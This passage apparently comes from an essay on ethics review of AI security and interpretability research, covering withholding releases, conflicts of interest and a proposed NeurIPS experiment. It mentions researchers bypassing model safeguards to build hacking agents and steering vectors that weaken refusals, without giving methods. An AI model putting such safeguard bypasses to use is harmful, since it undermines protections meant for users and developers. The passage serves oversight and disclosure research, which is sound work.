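| Reported a concrete countermeasure | 4 | 4 |
| Reported a concrete countermeasure or general security advice | 11 | 7 |

The four concrete countermeasures in the right-hand column were decisions to withhold. None of those 27 papers also gave defenders specific advice about AI attackers. Papers that released their work offered some kind of help slightly more often, but the difference is only four papers, and chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about 40% of the time.

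These figures are a reason to doubt that secrecy is a sign of care. Counting every unreleased program as a responsible decision would give 27 such decisions instead of 4. Withholding may still be useful, because keeping a dangerous tool private could prevent more harm than a page of advice.

Papers that mentioned misuse were more likely to include at least general advice (52%, versus 9% of the others). This suggests that asking authors to think about misuse may help, although authors who care about misuse may be more likely both to mention it and to give advice. Concrete countermeasures appeared in 23% of the papers that mentioned misuse and 4% of the others, but this difference was not statistically significant.

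The comparison between the two groups of papers offers little support for peer review. The papers from the citation search discussed ethics about one and a half times as often as the peer-reviewed papers from the database and included all the cases of restricted access, but they also released code or prompts more often (68% versus 40%). None of these differences was statistically significant, and most of the papers predate the stricter conference rules, so the comparison is weak evidence about what a good review process could achieve.

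Happe and Cito doubt that the new rules will close the gap. All six security conferences can reject a paper for poor handling of ethics, but authors can satisfy most of the requirements by describing possible harms. They see the same pattern in a 2022 analysis of NeurIPS impact statements by Ashurst and colleagues, and conclude that a norm alone doesn't make authors deal with harm. USENIX Security, one of the six, goes further by requiring authors to list what they did to reduce each harm or, if they did nothing, the risks that remain.

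That requirement would suit steering research well. Researchers could write that anyone who has the model can reverse the vector and that they know of no way to prevent it. This would be more informative than "not applicable", and they wouldn't have to invent a defense.

The numbers themselves shouldn't be applied to interpretability. A hacking agent is a finished tool that someone can use against a stranger's computer, whereas many interpretability papers describe how a model handles grammar or arithmetic and need no countermeasure. The closest comparison is with the small group of studies that release something able to weaken safeguards, but nobody has audited those in the same way. An audit would need to record whether authors withheld a vector on purpose, whether readers could rebuild it from the code, and whether the authors told the developer.

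Nine of the hacking papers also bypassed an AI model's safeguards to make the agent work, and none reported telling the model's provider. Happe and Cito suspect that researchers see the bypass as a routine step rather than a finding. Interpretability researchers could do the same. A team that weakens a model's refusals only to test a new measuring method may not think it has anything to disclose.

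### When reviewers have something at stake

Colleagues inside an organization can review a project much earlier than a conference can. They can question an experiment before anyone runs it and stop a release before outsiders have a copy. Differential publishing also fits naturally into internal policies like those of Conjecture and Apollo Research, since it requires someone to choose the audience for each result. For research on people, NeurIPS accepts internal review or review by peers where no formal process exists. A small interpretability group could have misuse risks reviewed in the same way, by asking two researchers at another university to read its release plan.

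Internal reviewers often depend on the organization whose work they judge, which makes their review less trustworthy. Suppose a company's interpretability team discovers a simple way to weaken the company's own open-weight model two weeks before the next version comes out, and the managers decide to keep the result private. They may want to protect the public or the launch, and outsiders couldn't tell which.

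Two questions would help to tell whether the managers are withholding the result out of concern for safety or for the launch. Would they also withhold it if it concerned a competitor's model? And have they privately warned the companies that host the current version? A concern for safety would favor that warning, even though telling nobody would better protect the launch. The internal reviewers should record their answers so that an outsider could later check whether the company applied the same standard to everyone.

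Conferences have better protection against some conflicts of interest. At NeurIPS, reviewers can't see a submission if they and one of its authors have declared the same employer or university from the past three years. Close relatives, former doctoral advisers and recent co-authors also count as conflicts.

These rules mainly concern ties between reviewers and authors, so a Google employee could be asked to review a university paper that exposes a weakness in Google's Gemma models. The employee might know the model unusually well, but might also prefer a milder paper. NeurIPS also requires reviewers to keep submissions confidential, so the employee couldn't warn colleagues about the weakness. Submitting a paper therefore doesn't replace notifying the developer, even if one of its employees reviews it.

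Ethics reviews generally keep authors anonymous, which helps an unknown team get the same treatment as a famous laboratory. But an ethics reviewer may then not know whether a reassuring statement about a model's safeguards comes from the company that sells the model. NeurIPS requires authors to declare their funding and competing interests only after acceptance, in the paper's final version. It could keep authors' names hidden and still tell ethics reviewers whether any of them work for the model's developer.

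### How to find out whether review works

No one can tell from the public record how often ethics review changes a release. NeurIPS doesn't publicly label flagged submissions, and an ethics review becomes public only if the paper is accepted and its authors agree. This protects authors from suspicion over a flag that may be mistaken. NeurIPS could keep that protection and still publish how many papers reviewers flagged over a planned release, how often ethics reviewers recommended changing the release, and how often the authors changed it.

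Those totals would miss authors who became more careful because they expected a review. NeurIPS already runs randomized experiments on its review process and could use one to measure that effect too. For steering and interpretability papers, it could give half the authors the current safeguards question and the other half a version that covers code, vectors and SAEs. Researchers who didn't know which version each author had received could then compare what the two groups released, what usage guidelines they added and whether they told a developer.

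If 10 of 100 authors restricted or explained a release under the current question and 25 of 100 did so under the new one, the difference would be unlikely to be due to chance. The researchers would still have to check whether the restrictions made sense, because withholding harmless vectors would make the research less useful without making anyone safer. They should also separately count the papers whose code was public before submission. If the new question made a difference only for the other papers, NeurIPS would have good reason to ask it before authors post their work.
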